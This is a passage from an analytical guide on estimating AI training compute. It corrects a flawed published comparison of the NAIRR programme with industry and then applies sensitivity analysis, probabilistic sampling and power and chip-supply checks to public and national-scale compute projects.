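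The lifetime calculation estimates how many FLOP each side could perform in total, following the method of Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study. The author used that study's doubling time of 2.1 years for 32-bit arithmetic and derived one of 0.8 years for 16-bit arithmetic. Industry's budget is based on Stanford HAI's annual figures for private investment in AI, extrapolated linearly.

Finally, the author divided the lifetime totals by the training compute of Gemini Ultra to show how many such models each side could train.

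| Result | NAIRR | Industry | Industry / NAIRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOP/s) | 3.07 × 10²⁰ | 6.13 × 10²¹ | 20 |
| Lifetime total at 16 bits (FLOP) | 1.96 × 10³⁶ | 4.05 × 10³⁸ | 207 |
| Lifetime total at 32 bits (FLOP) | 3.26 × 10³⁴ | 7.19 × 10³⁶ | 221 |
| Gemini Ultra runs at 16 bits | 39 billion | 19 trillion | 482 |
| Gemini Ultra runs at 32 bits | 652 million | 227 billion | 348 |

The author called the billions of training runs unrealistic and added that a first attempt at this kind of calculation could have gone wrong in many ways. The article also lists three assumptions that make the estimate too high: that the GPUs run non-stop, that they are the only cost, and that training runs at peak speed, when it typically achieves 20 to 70 per cent of that.

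The effects of those three simplifications are far too small to explain the result. If only 18 per cent of the budget reached accelerators, as in the full-service budget, and the chips ran at 20 per cent utilisation, the 16-bit total would fall by a factor of 28. The remaining compute would still be enough to train Gemini Ultra 1.4 billion times.

### Finding the error

The speed calculation provides the simplest test of the lifetime total. Six years is about 1.9 × 10⁸ seconds, so machines with the speed the author calculated would perform

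3.07 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 1.9 × 10⁸ s ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This figure already overstates the compute, because it assumes the last purchase runs for the full six years. The published 16-bit total for the same programme is about 34 million times as large, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

Converting the total into chips shows that the total is wrong. An H100 running at full speed for six years performs about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so reaching 1.96 × 10³⁶ FLOP would take about 10 trillion H100s. Near the end of 2025, the world's entire stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The programme would need about 700,000 times as many, and could afford them only if each cost about a fiftieth of a cent. The speed calculation implies about 310,000 H100s.

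The 0.8-year doubling time greatly overstates future price-performance, but it can't be the main cause of the error. The published total amounts to 8.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP per dollar, so one dollar would be enough to train 17 Gemini Ultras. Hardware from late 2025 provides about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar over six years at full speed. Even if price-performance doubled every 0.8 years from then on, it would take about 20 years to reach the published figure.

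The 32-bit total has the same problem, although its doubling time of 2.1 years is more reasonable. It implies 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP per dollar. At that doubling time, hardware would take more than 40 years to reach this figure, starting from the best 32-bit chip in Epoch AI's 2023 study. So a large error must affect both totals, but the published results don't show which step introduced it.

The run counts also contain a smaller error. Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and CSET's estimate that the NAIRR pilot could train it in 153 days at full speed implies the same figure. Dividing the NAIRR's totals by 5 × 10²⁵ gives exactly the published run counts, but dividing industry's totals gives 8.1 trillion runs at 16 bits and 144 billion at 32 bits, not the published 19 trillion and 227 billion. The article therefore puts industry's advantage at two orders of magnitude in FLOP but three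 in training runs, although the two ratios should be the same.

### What remains of the estimate

The speed calculation still gives a plausible result. Its 310,000 H100s are close to the 324,000 H100-equivalents in the projection above, but this is partly luck, because two differences in the assumptions largely offset each other. The calculation assumes that all the money goes on chips, compared with 60 per cent in the projection, and it uses a starting price of 30,000 dollars, compared with 11,300 dollars per H100-equivalent.

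The ratios are also more reliable than the totals, because an error common to industry and the NAIRR cancels. This fits the lifetime results, where the 16-bit totals are about 60 times the 32-bit ones but the ratio of industry to the NAIRR changes only from 221 to 207. The ratios in the run counts are less reliable, because their error affects only industry.

The figure of 20 in the speed calculation is the ratio of the two budgets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* reported estimates by the research firm Omdia that Meta and Microsoft had each bought up to 150,000 H100s, and the other four companies 50,000 each. That makes 500,000 chips, or 15 billion dollars at 30,000 dollars each, which is 20 times 750 million. The result therefore doesn't depend on the forecast of price-performance.

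However, the comparison sets two years of the NAIRR's budget, 750 million dollars, against company purchases that the author describes as those of a single year, 2023. If the companies bought that many chips in each of the two years, the ratio would be 40.

Holding the purchases at their 2023 level also became unrealistic almost immediately. Omdia's estimates for 2024, which Fortune (2024) and Data Center Dynamics reported, cover five of the six companies:

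| Buyer | H100s in the 2023 estimate | Hopper chips in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 150,000 | 485,000 |
| Meta | 150,000 | 224,000 |
| Amazon | 50,000 | 196,000 |
| Google | 50,000 | 169,000 |
| Tencent | 50,000 | about 230,000 |

Total purchases rise from 450,000 chips to about 1.3 million. The two columns cover slightly different products, because Hopper, the H100's generation, also includes the H20, a much weaker version for China. Excluding Tencent, a Chinese company, purchases still grew about 2.7-fold. At Epoch AI's 2024 price of 28,000 dollars per chip, the four American companies' chips cost about 30 billion dollars, or 80 times the NAIRR's 375 million dollars a year.

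Nvidia's accounts suggest that the ratio kept rising. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's revenue from AI computing was 38.9 billion dollars in the year to January 2024, 102.3 billion in the following year and 111 billion in the nine months after that. It also reports that about half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Half of the nine-month figure, annualised, is about 74 billion dollars, nearly 200 times the NAIRR's annual budget. This excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves.

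The published industry total was also out of date before a programme starting in 2026 could have bought anything. It was 6.13 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 6.2 million H100s, and was meant to cover what six companies would buy over several years from 2026. By the end of 2025, five AI developers were already using a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

The lifetime calculation allows industry's budget to grow, but too slowly. Stanford HAI puts global private investment in AI at 104.3 billion dollars in 2023, 151.5 billion in 2024 and 344.7 billion in 2025. A straight line fitted to its figures for 2018 to 2023 gives about 160 billion for 2025, less than half the actual amount. The author acknowledged that AI budgets had been growing exponentially, and warned that the investment data might leave out publicly traded companies.

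Private investment isn't a measure of compute spending in any case, so a better growth forecast wouldn't turn 207 into a reliable ratio. Purchases of chips are a better basis for the correction:

| Quantity | Published estimate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's speed after the last purchase (FLOP/s) | 3.07 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| NAIRR's lifetime compute (FLOP) | 1.96 × 10³⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Gemini Ultra runs over six years | 39 billion | about 250 |
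| Industry's spending as a multiple of NAIRR's | 20 | about 200 at 2025 levels |

The corrected ratio of 200 covers only five companies' purchases from Nvidia and assumes that those purchases stop growing. If the companies instead increased their spending 1.7-fold a year, the recent growth rate of capital spending, they would spend about 1,100 times as much as the NAIRR over six years. They would have to spend more than a trillion dollars in the sixth year.

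### Four checks for a finished estimate

Writing the units beside every number catches many errors before they reach the result. For example, if price-performance is already in FLOP per dollar, multiplying it by seconds would inflate a six-year total by a factor of 189 million. Another error is to divide the H100's 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by Epoch AI's 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar without first multiplying the FLOP/s by 16 bits. This gives a price of about 700 dollars for an H100-equivalent, which is easy to spot as a mistake because real chips cost much more.

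An analyst should also check an estimate by converting it into a number of chips and a price per chip. The projection's 324,000 H100-equivalents cost an average of about 4,200 dollars each, less than a sixth of what an H100 cost in 2025. That is possible only if chips keep improving quickly. By year 4 the programme has to buy the speed of an H100 for 2,300 dollars, and an analyst who finds that price hard to believe should lower the growth rate. The check works best with only the money spent on chips, because dividing the whole budget by the number of chips overstates their price.

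A second method should start from different data, or it may repeat the first method's mistakes. For the first instalment, the analyst can use the price of a complete server rack. IntuitionLabs cited a cost of 5.7 million dollars to buy and deploy a rack of 72 GB300s, so 750 million dollars would pay for about 130 racks. At 16 bits, those racks equal about 24,000 H100s, compared with 40,000 in the main projection and 28,000 with Nvidia's 16-bit prices. The main projection therefore looks optimistic, but methods with different cost assumptions can reasonably differ by a factor of 1.7. When they differ by a factor of millions, the analyst has to find the mistake, because averaging the results is useless.

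The last check is to compare the result with a cluster that exists. The first instalment would buy a cluster about seven times the size of Britain's Isambard-AI, counting each of that machine's 5,448 chips as one H100. That is large but believable for 750 million dollars. The published lifetime total would need about 7 million data centres the size of Colossus 2, all running at full speed for six years. The comparison works best with a cluster whose chip count and numerical precision are public. For a projection several years ahead, a site under construction is a fairer comparison than one already running, if it will open near the purchase date.

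## Testing which assumptions change the conclusion

The worked case uses a single value for each input to reach 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but several of those values could be wrong by a factor of two or more. An analyst can test them by changing one input at a time, varying all of them together, or calculating how wrong an input would have to be to reverse a conclusion.

### Changing one input at a time

*Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, sets out the simplest procedure. The analyst recalculates the result with one input at a low value, then at a high value, while keeping every other input at its central value, and repeats this for each input.

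In the table, a result of 0.5 means half the central result. The first five rows show the effect on the programme's training compute up to the end of year six. The last two show the effect on industry's size as a multiple of the programme's.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Result at low | Result at high | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on accelerators | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 3.6 |
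| Annual growth in price-performance | 36% | 49% | 66% | 0.82 | 1.30 | 1.6 |
| Price of an H100-equivalent at year 0 | $16,200 | $11,300 | – | 0.70 | – | 1.4 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| Purchase schedule | Two-year delay, chips fixed at award | Years 0, 2 and 4, no delay | Everything at year 3.5 | 0.34 | 1.22 | 3.6 |
| Comparator, 2026 spending | $2 billion (one final run) | $25 billion (OpenAI's research compute) | $730 billion (four companies' capital spending) | 0.08 | 29 | 365 |
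| Annual growth in industry's compute, over six years | 2.5× | 5× for three years, then 2.5× | 5× | 0.125 | 8 | 64 |

The choice of comparator changes the ratio between the programme's compute and industry's by a factor of 365, while no assumption about the programme changes its compute by more than a factor of 3.6. Whether chips improve by 40 or 50 per cent a year therefore can't settle whether the programme is small beside industry. If chips improve by 66 instead of 36 per cent a year, the programme buys 2.2 times as much capacity in year 4. The lifetime total rises by a smaller factor, because the machines bought in year 0 run the longest and cost the same in both cases.

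Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which also supplies the range for utilisation, found a similar pattern when it projected how many models would use more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Hardware efficiency and the length of training runs had little effect, because their uncertainty spanned a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030. The investment scenarios in the article are closer together, at 30 billion and 1 trillion dollars for the largest cluster. The ranking of assumptions also changed with the date. The number of models near the frontier mattered a lot in the early years but very little by 2030, when 10²⁶ FLOP would be far below the frontier. An analyst who changes the question or the target year should repeat the test.

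Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that changing ten inputs one at a time leaves more than 99.75 per cent of the possible combinations untested. For the five inputs on the programme's side, the same calculation gives at least 84 per cent. Saltelli and colleagues consider the method adequate only for a linear model, in which the effects of the inputs add up.

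When an estimate is a product of factors, changing one factor generally has the same proportional effect whatever the values of the others. Halving utilisation, for example, halves the compute whatever the budget share is. The purchase schedule is an exception, because three instalments buy more compute than a single early purchase only if price-performance grows by more than about 28 per cent a year. A test that varied only the schedule would miss this reversal.

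### Sampling every input together

The table's rows don't give an overall range, a limitation that GAO's *The Limitations of Sensitivity Analysis* also points out. Setting all five of the programme's inputs to their worst values cuts its compute by a factor of about 31, and setting them all to their best triples it. Neither outcome is likely, because some errors will probably offset others.

Random sampling gives a better idea of the likely range than single values do. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) illustrate this with an example about the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. They multiply nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives one chance in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would almost certainly contain other civilisations. But when they draw the factors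 at random, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. The average product is still one in a billion, but the median is about 11 times lower, because a few small factors are enough to make the product tiny.

For a compute programme, the procedure is:

1. Give each input a distribution and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.
2. Draw one value of each input at random. Use the same growth rate and utilisation for all the instalments, because an error in either would probably affect every purchase.
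3. Calculate the programme's total compute from those values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results. The 500th and 9,500th mark the ends of the 90 per cent interval, and the 5,000th is close to the median. The proportion of results above a threshold estimates the probability of exceeding it.

A log-normal distribution suits most of these inputs. It treats a value twice the median as exactly as likely to be exceeded as a value half the median is to be undershot, and it never produces a negative price. If the 90 per cent range runs from L to H, the logarithm of the input follows a normal distribution with

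mean = (ln L + ln H) / 2

standard deviation = (ln H − ln L) / 3.29

*Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015) states that multiplying log-normal variables produces another log-normal variable, which is the mathematical reason for choosing that distribution. If the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up, so a simple case needs no simulation. The budget share can't exceed 1, so the analyst should discard any draw above that. The analyst should choose the comparator rather than sample it, because comparisons with a training run and with the capital spending of four companies answer different questions, and averaging over them would answer neither.

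Applied to the worked case, with the table's low and high values as 90 per cent ranges, the method gives these inputs:

| Input | 90% range | Median | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on accelerators | 0.18 to 0.65 | 0.34 | 38% |
| Utilisation | 20 to 60% | 35% | 28% |
| Delay, with chips fixed at award | 0 to 2 years | 1.3 years | 27% |
| Growth in price-performance | 36 to 66% | 50% | 5% |
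| Price of an H100-equivalent at year 0 | $11,300 to $16,200 | $13,500 | 3% |

(The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. The calculation treats the effects of delay and growth as separate factors, which is accurate to within about 15 per cent.)

The median total is 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 × 10²⁷ to 8.7 × 10²⁷. This interval is equivalent to about 50 to 410 training runs the size of GPT-4's. The worked case's total of 1.2 × 10²⁸ is above the interval, and the programme would have a 1 or 2 per cent chance of reaching it. Each of the worked case's inputs is possible, but the case combines a high budget share, a low starting price and no delay.

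GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* has a similar example for a fleet of 32 drones. The most likely costs of the components added up to 2.47 billion dollars, but a simulation put the chance of staying within that total at only about 15 per cent. Most components had more room to exceed their most likely cost than to fall below it.

The last column of the table is a sensitivity analysis in the strict sense, which Saltelli and colleagues distinguish from simply measuring how uncertain a result is. For an input X and a result Y, the share is

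V[E(Y | X)] / V(Y)

One measure of an assumption's importance is the expected percentage reduction in the variance of the logarithm of total compute from learning that assumption's true value. Learning the growth rate of price-performance would remove only 5 per cent of the variance, while learning what the budget has to cover would remove 38 per cent. Reading the terms of the award is therefore more useful than refining the price-performance forecast, unless the trend breaks down completely. Even price-performance growth of 6 per cent a year would only halve total compute.

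GAO warns that experts' minimum and maximum values typically cover only 60 to 85 per cent of possible outcomes. If each of the ranges above covers 70 per cent, the interval for total compute widens to between 5.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the worked case falls just inside it.

Sampling around an average can also hide disagreement between sources. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, had two estimates of how fast the compute used for AI was growing, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower one three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ninety per cent of their draws therefore fall between about 3.3 and 4.9, and almost none reach 6.3. Drawing from each estimate in some of the runs would have kept both possibilities. An analyst could do the same for industry's growth by using 2.5 in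 some runs and 5 in others.

Kumar and Manning also checked their model against the number of large AI models released from 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within its 90 per cent interval. This check is useful for catching gross errors, but it is a weaker test of how well the model predicts new years because they had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023.

### What cancels in a comparison with industry

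Much of this uncertainty disappears when the programme and a company buy the same hardware at the same time. Suppose the programme spends Bᵢ on its purchase number i, and the company spends kᵢ times as much on the same day. If both have the same budget share, utilisation and share of time for training, those factors appear in every term above and below the line and cancel. What remains is

C(industry) / C(public) = Σ (kᵢ × wᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = Bᵢ × pᵢ × Tᵢ

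If the company always spends the same multiple, k, it comes out of the sum. The weights then cancel too, which leaves

C(industry) / C(public) = k

The compute ratio equals the budget ratio, and price-performance has no effect on it, however fast or slowly chips improve.

If the company's multiple changes over time, the compute ratio is a weighted average of the multiples, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. Price-performance affects only the weights. Suppose the company spends 100 times as much as the programme at year 0, and its budget then grows 1.7-fold a year while the programme's stays flat. The multiples at years 0, 2 and 4 are 100, 289 and 835. If price-performance grows 36 per cent a year, the compute ratio is about 420. Growth of 66 per cent a year raises the ratio by 22 per cent, to about 510, while raising the programme's own compute by 59 per cent.

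Dropping the exclusive-spending assumption multiplies the ratio by a(industry) / a(public), so it has no effect if the two shares are equal. The table compares a programme that spends 750 million dollars with a company that spends 50 billion on the same day. The company spends 67 times as much, which is also the ratio of OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute in 2026 to the NAIRR plan's annual budget.

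| Case | Programme's share | Company's share | Company's FLOP/s per dollar, relative to programme's | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive spending on both sides | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67 |
| Equal shares | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 67 |
| Full-service programme | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1 | 185 |
| Lean programme | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1 | 51 |
| Company buys its own chips at cost | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 168 |
| Own chips, without counting 4-bit speed | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.8 | 253 |
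| Own chips and a full-service programme | 0.18 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 703 |

With equal shares, the programme gets about 40,000 H100-equivalents instead of 66,000 and the company gets 2.7 million instead of 4.4 million, so the company still gets 67 times as much. With unequal shares, the ratio ranges from 51 to 185.

The cases where the company uses its own chips use Epoch AI's figures for Google's TPU v6e and Nvidia's GB300. Google's procurement price is the right one to use, even though a government couldn't get it, because the comparison depends on what each side actually pays.

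Utilisation may not cancel out of the ratio either. If the company spends its 50 billion dollars on experiments that run at 20 per cent utilisation, and the programme trains models at 40 per cent, the ratio of useful FLOP falls from 67 to 33. It would not fall this way if the company spent the money on well-tuned final runs.

### How wrong an input would have to be

A break-even value is the value of an input at which the conclusion reverses. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), part of the British government's guidance on assessing public projects, calls this a "switching value" and finds it by trial and error or algebra. In its example, a project is forecast to cost 2 million pounds to set up, with benefits worth 3.54 million and other costs of 0.958 million. The project stops being worthwhile if the set-up cost reaches 2.582 million, 29 per cent above the forecast.

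If an estimate is the product of several inputs and comes to m times the threshold, the conclusion reverses when any one input falls below 1/m of its value. GAO's *Sensitivity Analysis in Cost Estimating* calls an input sensitive if a change of 10 to 50 per cent would alter the choice between options, and very sensitive if a change of less than 10 per cent would do so. HM Treasury's set-up cost would therefore count as sensitive.

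**The programme cannot match a leading company.** To match OpenAI's estimated research compute in 2026, the programme would need 25 billion dollars a year instead of 375 million, or would have to pay one sixty-seventh of OpenAI's price for chips. Better management could not close the gap. Raising the budget share from 0.60 to 1 and utilisation from 40 to 100 per cent, both impossible in practice, would multiply the programme's compute by only 4.2 and leave OpenAI with 16 times as much.

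Comparing computing capacity leads to the same conclusion from different data. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 44 times what the first instalment would buy. Even after its last purchase, in year 4, the programme would have less than a fifth of OpenAI's 2025 capacity.

Comparing the programme with a smaller company, such as MiniMax or Z.ai, would reverse the conclusion. "A leading company" therefore has to mean one of the largest developers, and the analyst should say which one.

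**The programme can train one model with as much compute as GPT-4.** In the worked case, a 100-day run uses 6.5 times GPT-4's training compute if the whole first instalment buys one cluster, but only 1.7 times if the cluster comes from one award of 200 million dollars. The table gives the value at which each input, changed alone, would bring the run below GPT-4's training compute.

| Input | Central value | Break-even, whole first instalment | Break-even, one award |
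|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on accelerators | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 6% | 23% |
| Price of an H100-equivalent | $11,300 | $73,000 | $19,500 |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 15 days | 58 days |

For the whole instalment, every break-even value is far outside the plausible range. For one award, a full-service budget or 20 per cent utilisation would reverse the conclusion. That conclusion is sensitive on GAO's scale, because a 42 per cent fall in the budget share or utilisation reverses it.

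Smaller errors can also reverse the conclusion when combined. If the budget share falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the run still reaches 1.15 times GPT-4's compute. If the share stays at 0.60 but the programme pays 16,200 dollars per H100-equivalent, the run reaches 1.2 times. With both changes, it reaches only 0.8 times. When budget share, price and utilisation are sampled from their ranges, the chance of a GPT-4-sized run in 100 days is about 97 per cent on the whole instalment but only 26 per cent on one award.

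Access rules can also change the conclusion. In the central case, the training run needs the whole machine for 58 days, or 16 per cent of its annual hours. The hardware could train the model, but a limit of 10 per cent per project would prevent the run, as would the 3 per cent limit in the British open-access call.

**The programme gives researchers far more than they had.** The first instalment would buy about ten times the capacity of the 2024 NAIRR pilot. If "far more" means at least three times as much, the conclusion fails at year 0 when the budget share is below 0.17, just under the full-service figure. It also fails if a full-service programme pays 16,200 dollars per H100-equivalent, because capacity is then only 2.2 times the pilot's. Later purchases would still bring capacity to about 14 times the pilot's by year 4, even with the same two assumptions and price-performance growth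 of only 36 per cent.

The claim about total capacity is fairly safe, but whether each researcher gets more is much less certain, because that depends on how many projects share the GPUs. In 2026, the pilot has about four H100-class GPUs per project. The programme's 324,000 H100-equivalents at year 4 would provide four each for 81,000 projects, but the NAIRR plan's goal was to serve 150,000 researchers. If each of them ran a separate project, the average would fall to about two.

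### The budget needed to keep a constant ratio

Because price-performance cancels, a programme can't rely on better chips to keep up with a company that buys the same ones. Its budget has to grow as fast as the company's. To hold its compute at a fraction ρ of a developer's, the programme needs in year t

B(t) = ρ × S(0) × s^t × a(industry) / a(public)

Here S(0) is the developer's compute spending in the first year and s is the factor by which it grows each year.

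OpenAI's growth rate depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute spending grows from 5 billion dollars in 2024 to 25 billion in 2026, which is about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's capacity grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025, which is about 4.1-fold a year. Dividing that rate by the 1.49-fold improvement in price-performance gives spending growth of about 2.8-fold a year, close to the threefold growth that You reported for OpenAI's total compute spending.

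The table starts from OpenAI's research spending of 25 billion dollars in 2026 and assumes equal budget shares. The NAIRR plan's starting budget of 375 million dollars equals 1.5 per cent of that spending, and a starting budget of 2.5 billion equals 10 per cent. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Annual growth in OpenAI's research compute spending | Budget in 2031 to hold 1.5% | Six-year total | Budget in 2031 to hold 10% | Six-year total |
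|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 5.3 | 12 | 35 | 83 |
| 2.2× | 21 | 38 | 140 | 250 |
| 3× for three years, then 1.7× | 29 | 61 | 195 | 410 |
| 3× | 91 | 137 | 608 | 910 |

The last row is implausible for OpenAI as well as for a government, because it implies that OpenAI would spend about 6 trillion dollars on research compute in 2031. If only 40 per cent of the public budget goes to chips, compared with 50 per cent of OpenAI's, the public spending required in every row rises by a quarter.

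A legislature is unlikely to commit to raising a budget by 70 per cent or more every year. It could instead set a fixed target, such as a GPT-4-sized run on one machine. In the central case, meeting that target would take 115 million dollars of a single award at year 0 and about 52 million two years later. With a budget share of 0.40 and Nvidia's prices, the year-0 cost rises to about 250 million, above the plan's limit for one award.

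## Where the method stops working

The method assumes that chips cost the same however many the programme buys. That is a safe assumption for the NAIRR plan, which would spend about as much on accelerators over six years as industry spends in two days. A much larger buyer would push prices up, and could run short of chips, electricity or time to build. For programmes of every size, the method counts only arithmetic, and two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do.

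### A national project the size of Apollo

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated the largest training run the US government could complete by the end of 2027 if it pooled private AI resources and spent as heavily as it once did on the Apollo moon programme. At Apollo's peak, about 0.8 per cent of US GDP went to NASA. The same share today is about 244 billion dollars a year, 650 times the yearly budget in the NAIRR plan. Berg and Ho neither recommend such a project nor predict one. Their calculation for a 100-day run is

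0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar × 8.64 × 10⁶ s × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The result is about 5,600 times GPT-4's training compute. The last column of the table shows how another plausible value for each term would change this result.

| Term | Meaning | Effect of another value |
|---|---|---|
| $244 billion | Spending per year | 0.5× at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP |
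| 0.8 | Share spent on hardware | 0.87× if 40% of the budget reaches the chips |
| 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² | Three yearly purchases, with price-performance growing 30% a year | 1.18× at 49% a year |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | An H100's 16-bit speed per dollar | 1.6× for Nvidia's main chips in late 2025 |
| 8.64 × 10⁶ s | 100 days | 1.65× for 165 days |
| 0.4 | Utilisation | 0.63× at 25% |
| 2 | Gain from training at 8 bits instead of 16 | 0.5× at 16 bits |

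The price-performance term implies a price of about 45,000 dollars for an H100, but the chip alone cost 26,000, so the term seems to include the rest of the server. Combined with the 0.8 factor, this means about 46 per cent of the money is spent on chips, close to the earlier central estimate of 40 per cent.

The schedule is tighter than the formula implies. A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start by late September, and the hardware bought in all three years must be installed by then. If the third purchase arrives too late, the total falls by 42 per cent.

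Berg and Ho also estimate the compute from Nvidia's revenue. They take the AI hardware already in the United States, worth about 99 billion dollars, and add about 230 billion dollars of new hardware a year. Together these would equal 27 million H100s, which they say could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic from their first method, the same chips would perform only 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require 65 per cent utilisation. The discrepancy doesn't undermine their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which is close to the lower result.

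### Chip supply and prices

At 46 per cent of the budget, the project would spend about 113 billion dollars a year on accelerators. In the last quarter of 2025, industry was spending at a rate of about 240 billion dollars a year. The project would therefore increase demand by almost half, so it can't expect to pay the old price.

A simple case shows how much this could matter. Suppose factories can't produce more chips in the short run, and other buyers keep spending the same number of dollars. If they spend M and the project spends B, the price rises by a factor of (M + B)/M, and the project gets only

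M / (M + B)

of the chips it expected. With M at 240 billion and B at 113 billion, that is 68 per cent. If the market is 1.7 times as large a year later, as the recent trend implies, the share rises to 78 per cent. The NAIRR plan's first instalment would lose about 0.2 per cent. By this formula, a buyer could spend more than 12 billion dollars a year on accelerators before losing 5 per cent of its chips, so most public programmes can ignore the effect.

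The price would rise less if factories expanded, and more if other companies responded by buying early. H100 rental prices rose in 2026 even without a national project. Pooling would avoid much of the price rise, because the government would take over chips that companies had bought or ordered instead of bidding against them. But the companies would lose the use of those chips. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out price effects, and that a war over Taiwan, one possible reason for starting such a project, could cut off Nvidia's supply.

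The number of chips is less of an obstacle than it looked in 2025. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that 20.2 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At the late-2025 rate, chipmakers would sell another 27 million in about five quarters. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the project would need between a fifth and a quarter of all chips sold in 2026 and 2027.

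### Electricity

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. They start from the rated power of an eight-GPU H100 server, 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip:

27 million × 1.275 kW ≈ 34 GW

Cooling and other overheads add 10 per cent, which brings the total to 38 gigawatts. Newer chips use less power for the same speed, and Berg and Ho assume efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year. Their final figure implies that the project's average chip would be about twice as efficient as an H100, which lowers the requirement to about 18.5 gigawatts. They then multiply by a utilisation of 0.4.

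That last step is hard to justify. A chip that achieves 40 per cent of its peak arithmetic speed uses more than 40 per cent of its rated power, because it also draws power while moving data and waiting. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured an eight-GPU H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. It drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model with 13 billion parameters, and 8.43 kilowatts in a stress test designed to load every GPU and processor.

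One air-cooled server may not represent a large cluster. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines the Brookhaven data with measurements from a commercial operator, including a run on 64 servers that trained a model of GPT-3's size. Those servers averaged 7.67 kilowatts each. Across the nine workloads, average power ranged from 45 to 76 per cent of rated power. The lowest figure came from an image model that processed its data in such small batches that the GPUs were busy only 36 per cent of the time. Even this badly tuned job used more than the 40 per cent that Berg and Ho assume.

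Replacing 0.4 with 0.76 raises the estimate from 7.4 to about 14 gigawatts. The power supply also has to cover peaks. One server in the 64-server runs reached 8.76 kilowatts, 86 per cent of the rating, and the power draw of language-model training rises and falls in steps. If every server reached that level at once, the project would need about 16 gigawatts.

Existing data centres provide a separate check. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026. IT power covers the computing equipment but not the cooling.

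| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent | IT power for 27 million (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 | 23 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 | 34 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 | 22 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 0.88 | 24 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 | 22 |

Power and chip counts have to come from the same date. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, while Epoch AI's dashboard already gave it 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Combining those two figures would put the project's power requirement at only 17 gigawatts. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* pairs the 946 megawatts with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, which gives 23 gigawatts. The power estimates are also uncertain.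 Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

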